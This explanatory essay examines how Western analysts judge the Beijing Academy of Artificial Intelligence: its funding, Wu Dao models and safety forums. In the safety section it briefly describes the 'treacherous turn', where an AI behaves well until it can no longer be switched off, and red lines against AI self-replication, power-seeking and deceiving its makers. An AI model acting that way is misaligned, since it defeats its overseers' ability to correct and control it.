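# How Western analysts assess the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

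## What is BAAI, and who are the outsiders who study it?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that builds large AI models, pays scientists at other institutions to do research of their own choosing, and holds one of China's main AI conferences every year. Its Chinese name is Zhiyuan, so some writers in English call it the Zhiyuan Institute. Readers abroad know it mainly for Wu Dao, a series of large models it began to release in 2021, and for hosting talks between Chinese and Western scientists about the dangers of advanced AI. A handful of analysts outside the Chinese state have followed it, some since its first year, and they have not settled on one view of it.

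### A city institute with national backing

BAAI dates from November 2018, but accounts of who founded it differ slightly. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, says the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Beijing city government jointly announced a "Zhiyuan Action Plan" and established the academy. ChinAI (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, credits the city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the university district, with MOST in a supporting role. In 2021, the Beijing Municipal Government named the commission and the district as founders, but not the ministry. The difference matters a little in judging how national an institution BAAI is. Most likely, the city set it up and the ministry gave its endorsement and some money. Peking University, Tsinghua University and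 the Chinese Academy of Sciences also backed it, as did companies including Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii and Xiaomi.

The city of Beijing created the Zhiyuan plan in response to the national New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which set broad goals and left ministries and local governments to work out the steps. Beijing's science commissioner, Xu Qiang, set four tasks for the city's plan: build an open-source platform, set up a joint laboratory for basic questions (including ethical ones), find and train elite researchers, and make the city a global hub. As DigiChina pointed out, the plan came with no major public document and no stated targets, so outsiders had no standard for judging its success. The city later set a target for BAAI, whose declared goal by 2021 was to rank among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first ten years, by 2028.

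BAAI describes itself as "a private non-profit organization", which is probably why some Western accounts call it "private". Other writers prefer "government-sponsored" or "state-backed". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists BAAI among institutes funded mostly or wholly by the state, and names the city and MOST as its funders. Using only one of these labels will mislead some readers, because "private" fairly describes BAAI's legal form, which is neither a government department nor part of a university, while "state-backed" fairly describes its budget.

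Neither word shows how much freedom the researchers have. DigiChina reported that scientists on BAAI grants could pursue any project they liked, except those on BAAI's unpublished "negative list". The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) describes a similar but wider city model, with long-term funding, more say for researchers over topics and spending, and evaluation by milestones over long cycles.

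Three men have led the institute. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang worked at HP Labs in Silicon Valley, then at Microsoft's China business, where he became chief technology officer, and later at a venture capital firm. Huang Tiejun, of Peking University, was dean from the early days. Wang Zhongyuan was head by June 2024, according to Jiang's report from that year's conference, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (2024), though the IAPS paper still listed Huang as dean that October. Huang continued to speak for the institute, and in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) he describes its task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

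BAAI's research has changed more than its other activities. It began with four areas: the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, chips and system structures, and information retrieval. BAAI also had a centre for open data and another for AI ethics and safety, which released the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. By November 2021 it had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers, according to the city. Its newest work is more applied. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial newspaper, describes four AI agents that BAAI launched in June 2026. One, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads heart scans, and another helps scientists with literature reviews and experiment design.

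BAAI also planned to fund 300 AI experts as scholars over three years, at about $71,000 a year according to ChinAI. By early 2020 it had admitted 65, only four of whom worked in the private sector. The city reported 94 part-time scholars in late 2021. That looks like a large shortfall, though 94 may be the number active at the time rather than everyone BAAI had admitted.

The conference has run since 2019, when 1,500 people attended and a vice minister of science and a vice mayor, Yin Yong, spoke. Yin returned as mayor to address the 2025 opening, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The attendance of officials of that rank shows that the city regards the event as its own, though it doesn't prove influence over policy.

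### Not to be confused with BIGAI

A second Beijing institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), has a similar name and similar patrons. It opened in 2020 with backing from the city and MOST, under Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls it unique among Chinese laboratories in openly taking artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its sole mission. BAAI made its name with very large models trained on large amounts of data, whereas BIGAI advertises "small data, big tasks", an approach that draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology. CSET notes that BIGAI deliberately avoids very large language models.

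CSET's categories can add to the confusion between BAAI and BIGAI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists BIGAI among the mainstream, computational laboratories and BAAI among the brain-inspired ones, even though its entry for BAAI includes Wu Dao 2.0, a large model of the mainstream type. The brain-inspired label is partly justified, because BAAI did set out to combine neuroscience with computing. But a reader who relied only on the categories would get the contrast between the two institutes nearly backwards.

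### Who is watching, and from where

Ding studies Chinese AI by translating Chinese texts. He was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa, and he started sending colleagues his translations while he was a student at Oxford, where he had come across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy that few Western analysts had digested. In McKinsey Global Institute's podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that each week he picks a piece he enjoyed reading, translates it in full and adds comments. This helps him see how Chinese writers talk to one another, including about weaknesses they would not advertise abroad. But about half of what he translates comes from technology media that publish through the messaging app WeChat, as he told Costigan (2020) in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*. Those outlets follow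 products and personalities. They would not carry a ministry's internal argument about what to do with BAAI's advice, and Ding can translate only published texts.

CSET also reads Chinese sources, but for a different purpose. It studies how new technology affects security and writes for policymakers. Hannas and colleagues examined about 30 Chinese organisations to find out which were working towards "general AI", by which they mean broadly capable systems that can act on their own in unfamiliar situations. They chose the organisations by professional standing, accomplishments, published research and stated intentions. They wanted to use the results in a "watchboard", a monitoring system that would give early warning of Chinese advances.

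That approach is broad enough to find names, affiliations and links between laboratories that a reader of the technology press would miss, though its authors admit they may have overlooked something important "hiding in plain sight". It seems weakest on the declarations.

A laboratory director who wants state money has a strong incentive to describe the work in grand terms. In submissions to state bodies, Zhu compared BIGAI to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Such language is evidence both of ambition and of what an applicant thinks officials want to hear, and analysts can rarely separate the two using open sources.

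The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, uses fieldwork as well as Chinese-language sources and data, according to its *China AI Initiative*. Matt Sheehan, the initiative's co-director, says in *About Matt* that he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016. This approach gives a sense of arguments still in progress. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) passed on rumours that leading Chinese figures and institutions were pressing for a national AI safety institute and that the government was seriously considering it. The following year, China unveiled a counterpart to the foreign institutes, with BAAI among its members. The rumours were worth reporting, but readers in 2024 could not check them. Carnegie is also a participant, since Scott Singer, the other co-director, convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI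 experts. The Chinese scientists easiest to meet that way are those who want to talk to foreigners, and they may not be typical.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that advises on AI safety, supports the people in China who work on it and promotes international cooperation, so it is not strictly a Western observer. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its English newsletter, states that Concordia AI has no government affiliation and takes no government money. The issue also reports on a day-long safety forum that Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated at BAAI's 2023 conference. Concordia AI had a closer view than anyone else in this group of who came and what they said, but it also has the most to lose by writing that the forum was for show. Its factual reports deserve a good deal of trust, but if it doesn't mention a problem, that is weaker evidence that none existed.

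These observers also work with one another and draw on each other's research. Ding held a fellowship at CSET in 2019. The IAPS paper began its search for Chinese safety institutions with the publications of Concordia AI and Sheehan, and Singer later wrote with its authors. When several of them agree about BAAI, they may be repeating a single observation.

### Two words that mislead

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and a translator often has to guess which. Sheehan cites a phrase that Communist Party leaders used for years, "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". An English reader who sees only "safe" and "controllable" will think of machines escaping human control. Sheehan judges from the context that the leaders meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The word also covers cybersecurity and the policing of politically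 sensitive content, so the number of documents that mention *anquan* is a poor measure of concern over extreme risks.

The word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", comes up often in BAAI's own activities. DigiChina kept both meanings when it described the ethics centre's work on "safety or security principles". The IAPS paper uses three English names for one committee on which BAAI sits, with "safety", "security" and "safety/security" in turn. Sometimes a neighbouring word shows which meaning is right. The 2023 forum paired *anquan* with "alignment", the technical term for making AI systems act as people intend, so there it clearly means "safety".

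The word "Beijing" can also mislead. Journalists and analysts use it for China's national government, as Sheehan does when he writes of Beijing's AI safety concerns, but in BAAI's name it means the city. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* uses both senses, referring to the national government in its headline and the municipal government in a picture caption about BIGAI's backers. Confusing the two makes a city project look like a national government order. Ding has long argued against the view that Chinese AI is directed from the top, and points out that local and provincial governments account for more than half of the country's public spending on science and technology.

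### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about BAAI comes from people answering different questions. One question is how much its research matters. Outsiders can partly answer it from the public record of BAAI's models, papers and staff, although Ding warns that even national AI capability is a "fuzzy concept" until somebody specifies what to compare.

It is much harder to establish whether BAAI's people mean what they say about AI risk, because they have other good reasons to say it. Sheehan raises this problem about the Chinese government, which signed an international declaration on AI risk in 2023. Officials may have shared the worry, or they may have wanted to keep China included in international discussions. The same doubt applies to BAAI, which gains foreign guests and prestige from its safety forums.

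BAAI lists "development policies" among the things it hopes to contribute to the city, but this aim does not show that it influences policy. Scientists' concerns can be sincere without affecting government decisions, and Sheehan treats the worries that surfaced among Chinese scientists around 2020 separately from the question of whether those worries had reached government deliberations.

A laboratory can be a useful host for meetings without having the best models. When the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in 2025, restricting its access to American technology, The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) presented the decision as a setback for international work on AI's risks. That judgement is about the meetings BAAI can convene and does not depend on whether Wu Dao succeeded.

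## How important is BAAI as a research laboratory?

When BAAI was a year old, ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) carried two differing opinions of it. The favourable one came from an anonymous contributor who had attended the conference. This contributor thought that local governments were making "immense efforts" to carry out the national AI plan and that BAAI's work was "ambitious and wide-ranging". The contributor also saw the scholars programme as an answer to China's shortage of top researchers. At the planned rate, the programme would cost $21.3 million a year with all 300 places filled, but only about $6.7 million for the 94 scholars the city counted in late 2021. Huang Tiejun, the dean, wanted younger scholars, and told the conference that Turing and Gödel had done groundbreaking work at 24.

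In his own comments underneath, Ding was much less impressed. He had checked Huang's claim that BAAI had released the world's largest object-detection dataset, a collection of labelled pictures used to train software to find objects in images. The paper that introduced the dataset, Objects365, came from the company Megvii, and Megvii's chief scientist was the supervising author. BAAI appeared in the acknowledgements, alongside two established funding programmes, one national and one municipal. Ding couldn't see what it had contributed beyond perhaps more money or some coordination. BAAI had also set up two of ten planned joint laboratories with industry, one with Megvii and one with the retailer JD.com, and Ding asked why those companies wouldn't just go to Tsinghua. His "cynical take" was that BAAI's contribution was mostly publicity, which would "let the bureaucrats believe they are doing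 cool AI things".

Ding's complaint is that Megvii would probably have made the dataset anyway, not that the dataset was bad. That is a fair test for a public research institute, but a hard one for BAAI to pass, because it will always share credit with the universities for the work of scholars who keep their jobs there. One dataset from an institute's first year is also weak evidence. Ding exempted BAAI's work on AI ethics and safety from his criticism, and doubted only the institute's value to "leading-edge technical research".

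He found Peng Cheng Lab, a state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, more interesting because it supplied computing power. Its CloudBrain system could already run at 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> operations a second), and the lab planned a machine ten times as powerful for universities and small companies to share. But he discounted the headline figure because CloudBrain seemed to link machines in several cities, which is less useful than one integrated supercomputer with the same total.

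### Ten times the size of GPT-3

On 31 May 2021 (some reference pages wrongly give 2022), BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion and Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion. Feng, in *US-China tech war*, a report for the South China Morning Post, called Wu Dao 2.0 the world's most sophisticated language model and wrote that more parameters generally mean more sophistication. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, was warier of the numbers but had no doubt that BAAI saw itself as "the OpenAI of China". He wrote that its senior people could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI.

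The comparison between Wu Dao 2.0 and GPT-3 doesn't work, because the two models use their parameters differently. GPT-3 is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every word. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* explains that in this design, a "gating network" sends each input to only one or a few of the model's many specialised parts.

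In a hypothetical model, 1.75 trillion parameters are divided into 100 experts of 17.5 billion each, and the gate picks one expert per word. The model has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only a tenth as many for each word. Real designs are more complicated, with experts inside individual layers and some parameters that serve every input, but they also use only some of their parameters for each word.

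*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation was used to train individual large language models. The table converts these estimates to petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

| Model | Developer | Design | Total parameters | Training computation (petaFLOP/s-days) |
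|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Dense | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Dense | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | Mixture of experts | 10 trillion | about 64 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI and partners | Mixture of experts | 1.75 trillion | unknown |

Alibaba's M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took about one fifty-seventh of the computation to train. Its design explains only part of the difference in computation, because the training run was also short, at ten days on 512 chips. The extra parameters do have some use, since they let a model store more without doing more computation per word. But ranking models by total parameters would put M6-10T far above both GPT-3 and Wu Dao 2.0, an order few people would defend.

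Outsiders can't do this calculation for Wu Dao 2.0, because Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. They found that the name covered a series of models, including a language model, a model that linked images with text, and an image generator called CogView. The release also included M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. Press reports of one system that could both write and predict the shapes of proteins were therefore wrong. The language model came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. BAAI's developers claimed records on nine international benchmarks, but on some tests the comparison with GPT-3 may not be valid, because the testers may have worded their prompts differently.

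Careful readers also get model sizes like these wrong. In one passage, Ding and Xiao say that BAAI and its partners trained a "brain-scale" model of 174 trillion parameters. Their own table lists that model, BaGuaLu, at 14.5 trillion and gives 174 trillion as the most the system could train.

FastMoE, a less famous part of the project, probably mattered more than Wu Dao 2.0 itself. Google's mixture-of-experts system needed Google's own chips. BAAI's researchers wrote FastMoE as an alternative that worked with PyTorch, a common programming framework, on off-the-shelf hardware. Du reports that they released the code for anyone to use, so other laboratories could build on it regardless of how good Wu Dao 2.0 was.

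### Who built the models?

Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They read the papers and the Chinese discussion around them, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models. They call BAAI "perhaps the most prominent actor" among three state-sponsored laboratories, the others being Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, and say it appears to be China's most ambitious project aimed openly at artificial general intelligence. This is a marked change of tone for Ding, but a judgement about BAAI's prominence doesn't answer his 2019 question about what it added.

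BAAI is listed as a developer of nine of the 26 models, and Tsinghua is a partner in seven of those nine. BAAI built the other two alone, both from November 2022: AltDiffusion, a multilingual model that works with more than text, and ALM, which did well on an Arabic-language benchmark. Two other models carry the Wu Dao name, but their listed developers are Renmin University and other institutions, not BAAI. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* presents Wu Dao as work led by Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist who was also BAAI's vice director of academics.

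Without BAAI, Tsinghua probably wouldn't have built all of these models, or built them so soon. Ding and Xiao point out that the Chinese government used to fund research mainly through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Large models need a lot of expensive computing at once, and grants to individual projects are poorly suited to that. The newer laboratories pool money, people and machines from government, universities and companies, an approach Ding and Xiao compare to "big science". They record that BAAI provided the computing for the main Wu Dao 2.0 language model. By 2021, then, BAAI was providing the kind of support that had led Ding to prefer Peng Cheng Lab.

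State laboratories didn't always lead the development of state-sponsored models. Baidu was the main developer of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, for example, and Peng Cheng Lab lent its machines to help train it. BAAI's role in a joint model could likewise range from leading the research to paying for the electricity, and a list of developers doesn't show which role it had.

Pooling researchers also had a drawback. In April 2022, readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in "A Roadmap for Big Model", BAAI's 200-page review of the field with nearly 100 co-authors. According to Ding and Xiao, journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write sections for them. Ding and Xiao take the episode as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate so many collaborators and check their work. The case is embarrassing, but it is only one, and it involved a literature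 review rather than a model or an experimental result.

### Is BAAI a brain-inspired laboratory?

In a 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues at CSET classed BAAI as brain-inspired and put it first on a list of ten such institutions. They gave its goal as "strong artificial intelligence" and credited it with a series of simulation platforms and an open-source platform for "bio-intelligence". They also called Wu Dao 2.0 comparable to GPT-3, a more generous assessment than the published evidence supported.

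BAAI is an unusual member of that list. Its entry is the only one of the ten that names a large language model, while one of the other institutions maps mammalian brains in fine detail and another works with cloned monkeys. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the 2021 conference that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer", a plain statement of the mainstream approach. Huang was more cautious at the same event, saying that big models alone would not be enough and describing plans for separate models of physics and of the life sciences.

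So the label leaves out the work that made BAAI known. Hannas and colleagues say that their categories merge in practice, and they describe the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation as belonging to two of them. They should have treated BAAI the same way. The mistake matters for a project meant to give early warning, because an analyst who followed BAAI only through neuroscience would have missed most of its output.

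Three years later, the same team published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that American companies have staked nearly everything on language models while China also backs other routes to general AI. A note in the paper lists BAAI among China's makers of language models, with companies such as Huawei and Baidu. The main text adds that BAAI has "a major stake" in brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce how a brain works. Together, these remarks describe a laboratory that pursues both approaches, which is more accurate than the team's earlier description.

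The paper is less convincing as evidence that BAAI has doubts about language models. Two of the critics it cites are leading BAAI figures, but neither rejects the technology. Tang thinks models will keep improving with size for a long time, though he expects human-level AI to need some contact with the physical world and hints from brain research. Huang wants to combine language models with brain-inspired systems and with robots that learn by acting. The outright opponent is Zhu Songchun of BIGAI, who thinks larger models can never reach human-level AI.

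Hannas and colleagues also searched the research literature and picked out 24 papers on problems that keep language models from becoming general. They counted 75 appearances by Chinese institutions on those papers. BAAI had three, BIGAI ten, Tsinghua 11 and Peking University 18. This count can't measure BAAI's research as a whole, because the papers were chosen on one theme. But one would expect BAAI to appear more than three times if its main business were brain-inspired alternatives to language models.

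### After the companies took the lead

Companies now build China's strongest models. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* attributes the rise of developers such as DeepSeek to open-source communities and a protected home market. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the start-up Moonshot AI, as an example of Chinese technical strength. Kimi K3 has only 1.6 times as many parameters as BAAI announced for Wu Dao 2.0 five years earlier, which is another reason not to judge models by size.

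Some of the people behind the company models had worked with or for BAAI. Tang founded Zhipu, which had 800 employees and a valuation of $2.5 billion by May 2024 and has since gone public. All three of his institutions worked on the GLM models. Tsinghua and BAAI were among the developers of the first in 2021, and Zhipu joined them for GLM-130B the next year. Yang Zhilin, who now runs Moonshot, co-wrote a paper with Tang in 2021 on controlling what language models produce. It is hard to say how much credit BAAI deserves for this, because nobody can show what these researchers would have done without it. Zhipu dates from 2019, before any Wu Dao model, and Tang was a Tsinghua professor throughout. But BAAI gave them a place to work at large scale before investors were keen to pay for it, and that may have been its most valuable contribution to Chinese AI.

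BAAI also gives away a good deal of its work. Its WuDaoCorpora dataset held 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English when Chinese developers had few such collections. In 2023 it released the Wu Dao 3.0 series, which, according to *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, included the Aquila language models, an image model called Emu and a system for evaluating models, all open-source. Such releases were more distinctive then, because developers can now get free Chinese language models elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seem to have caught up with or even passed the world's best.

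The institute has moved to areas with fewer rivals. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, a report for the state outlet China.org.cn, describes the WuJie series of June 2025. It included a "world model", which learns how its surroundings behave, a model for studying the brain rather than imitating it, and a model to act as a robot's brain. New versions followed in June 2026. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) lists Emu 3.5 and Brainμ 1.0 among them, along with FlagOS 2.1, software for running AI on several makers' chips. Zheng also reports a claim by BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, that its new heart-scan agent can diagnose as precisely as the top heart doctors at Anzhen Hospital.

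FlagOS looks like the most useful of these. MERICS counts limited access to advanced chips among China's main weaknesses, and software that works across different chips would make it easier to use whatever is available. No single chipmaker has much reason to write such software for its competitors. But in 2019, ChinAI's anonymous contributor doubted that Peng Cheng Lab's home-grown software would catch on, because researchers want the tools their collaborators already use. FlagOS still has to overcome that preference, and a version number doesn't show whether anyone has adopted it.

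No outside analyst seems to have published a full assessment of BAAI's research since the companies pulled ahead, so its current reputation can only be inferred from smaller signs. The titles of the 12 ChinAI issues that Ding (2026) published from March to early June mention DeepSeek twice, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud once each, and BAAI not at all. Titles are weak evidence, particularly as two of those issues were round-ups. Still, Western writers who have discussed BAAI lately, as The Wire China did when covering the Entity List, have tended to focus more on the meetings it hosts than on the models it trains.

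Attendance at BAAI's conference grew from 1,500 in 2019 to more than 10,000 in 2026, with another 5 million people watching online, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), a promotional release. This shows that BAAI can attract people, which is a different skill from doing research. Other organizations can attract people too. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted their own summit in Beijing in January 2026, with keynotes from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Tang spoke there as the founder of Zhipu.

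## Does BAAI's safety work show real concern about AI risk?

Arguments about whether "China" cares about AI safety tend to conflate three claims: that scientists at BAAI fear advanced AI, that the institute takes the danger seriously, and that the Chinese government does. Each can be true without the next, and each needs different evidence. What a scientist wrote about AI risk before the subject was fashionable, and for which readers, is good evidence of that scientist's views. BAAI's research, tests and decisions about releasing models are better evidence about the institute than its director's opinions. The best evidence about the government would be binding rules, especially any that slow down an industry it wants to grow.

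Actions that require sacrifice are stronger evidence of concern than statements, because people who don't care are less likely to take them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute worried about AI has a 90% chance of hosting a safety forum, and one that only wants prestige has a 70% chance. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance that the institute is worried at only 56% after seeing a forum. Now suppose the worried institute has a 30% chance of delaying a powerful model on safety grounds, and the prestige-seeker a 3% chance. A single delay would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 91%, while the lack of one would lower it only to about 42%. Western analysts have described several BAAI forums but no delayed model, so their evidence is mostly weak in both directions.

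### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* in May 2019, with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter. Most of the fifteen principles are general enough to appear in a company's ethics statement, but the one on long-term planning calls for "continuous research on the potential risks" of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Others call for more controllable systems and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The document doesn't specify who should do or fund the research.

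TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, compared the document with the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued a few days earlier. It found Beijing's version more substantial, partly because of the reference to superintelligence, and thought the drafters had probably written in good faith. But it found the principles hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was using AI to watch ethnic minorities, and it complained that they contained no concrete steps.

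The surveillance is a strong reason to doubt that the state would honour the clauses on privacy and dignity. It is weak evidence about whether Zeng worries about superintelligence, and his later record suggests that he does. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he signed the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that he warned the UN Security Council about it. Still, Zeng is a professor at another institution, so his record is only indirect evidence about BAAI. The companies' support was also less direct than TechNode reported when it listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. The official text instead names an industry alliance, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that all three companies belong to it.

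### What Huang Tiejun thinks

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's former dean and now its chairman, has the longest record on AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay, traces it back to 2015, when he published an article on a possible "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, though he admitted he couldn't tell whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". At the time, BAAI didn't exist and AI safety had little diplomatic value.

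In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and how to counter them. The IAPS paper calls it one of the most detailed Chinese academic treatments of AI escaping human control. It covers the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until people can no longer switch it off. Its proposed remedies are much weaker than its account of the dangers. As the Substack essay points out, Huang and his co-authors suggest evolutionary algorithms for giving machines human values, then call this extremely difficult and turn to copying a whole human brain. That looks more like too little sustained work on the problem than insincerity. Huang did not list his BAAI affiliation on the paper.

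He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. BAAI had no such model, so the pause would have demanded little of it and mainly held back OpenAI. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences. Asked whether capability and safety conflict, he answered that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that anyone would manage it.

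Most of the remarks collected in the essay come from Chinese platforms, and many from speeches to purely Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. The essay also suggests that some experts may want to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and that this motive is more likely where their interest is recent or thin. Huang's interest isn't recent, but he is also very enthusiastic about the technology. He has described AGI's "core mission" as guarding human civilisation and expanding it into space while people look after the Earth. He seems to believe in the danger but not to see it as a reason to stop.

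### The forums and the red lines

The full-day safety forum at BAAI's June 2023 conference was new for the institute. Concordia AI, which co-hosted it, wrote later that year that frontier risk had not been a common enough topic in 2020 to get its own discussion at either of China's two main AI conferences. BAAI held another forum in 2024. Speakers over the two years included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent safety advocate, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Some sessions were technical and covered topics such as "scalable oversight", which means helping people judge AI systems' work that is too complex for them to check unaided.

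These subjects are too specialised for a forum meant only to look good, but BAAI gave up little to host it. *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also spoke at the 2023 conference, where BAAI released its Wu Dao 3.0 models. An institute that wanted only famous guests and publicity for its products would also have found the programme attractive.

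On 10 and 11 March 2024 BAAI went a little further and co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. These are unofficial meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. BAAI's partner was the Safe AI Forum of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, according to FAR.AI's announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). *AI Safety in China #13*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, counts 24 signatories to the resulting statement, including BAAI's leadership.

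The signatories agreed on five things that AI systems should never do: copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers. The agreement isn't binding. But because BAAI builds large models, its leaders were endorsing limits on their own kind of work, and critics can now hold them to those limits. The two dialogues also called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, has supported a minimum for companies, though he and two other Chinese experts gave lower figures, between 10% and 20%. BAAI's own share would be a good test of its commitment, but BAAI doesn't seem to have published it.

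### Research and testing

Concordia AI bases its case that Chinese scientists are concerned about AI risk partly on what those scientists publish. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to May 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months. BAAI is not among the 11 key research groups they identified, each of which had at least one researcher who had guided three or more such papers. This may understate BAAI's contribution, because its scholars may publish under their university affiliations. But the 2026 Substack essay also finds that BAAI "has not been a major producer" of safety research, and that Huang's call for stronger shields doesn't match how the institute uses its resources.

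BAAI tests models on a platform called FlagEval, which mainly measures capability but also has a category for "safety and values". The IAPS paper found that some of the tests in this category check whether a model helps with crimes or cyberattacks, or gives away private information. Others check whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP" or harms the national image. As of October 2024, none checked whether a model could escape human control, although Huang had written about that danger three years earlier. Britain's AI Safety Institute was developing such tests, but according to the IAPS paper, no other government institute was known to be, so the gap was not unique to BAAI. Singer and colleagues credit BAAI and two other Chinese institutions with "substantial work" on safety evaluations, but warn that the quality and nature of such tests are sometimes unclear.

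Like BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and builds large models, but it is one of China's most active producers of safety research. Its SALAD-Bench test has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. So state funding and political limits can't explain why BAAI has done less. More likely, BAAI's leaders chose to put their effort into bringing people together.

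Concordia AI reached a similar view of the whole sector in its 2023 survey, which found that Chinese laboratories had largely been passive about governing frontier risk themselves. Many had ethics principles, but these were general, and the tests they disclosed mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content. The finding is more credible because Concordia AI takes consulting fees from companies in China and so had little to gain from publishing an unflattering result.

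### Does the state share the worry?

Sheehan argued in August 2024 that concern about AI risk had begun to move from China's leading scientists to its top policymakers. Part of his evidence was a decision that July in which the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, he looked at the context. The phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones. The official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, but not the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers.

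Sheehan also thought that China's leaders feared falling further behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI itself, and he acknowledged that geopolitics might explain their interest in international agreements. In 2025, BAAI joined CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues write that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

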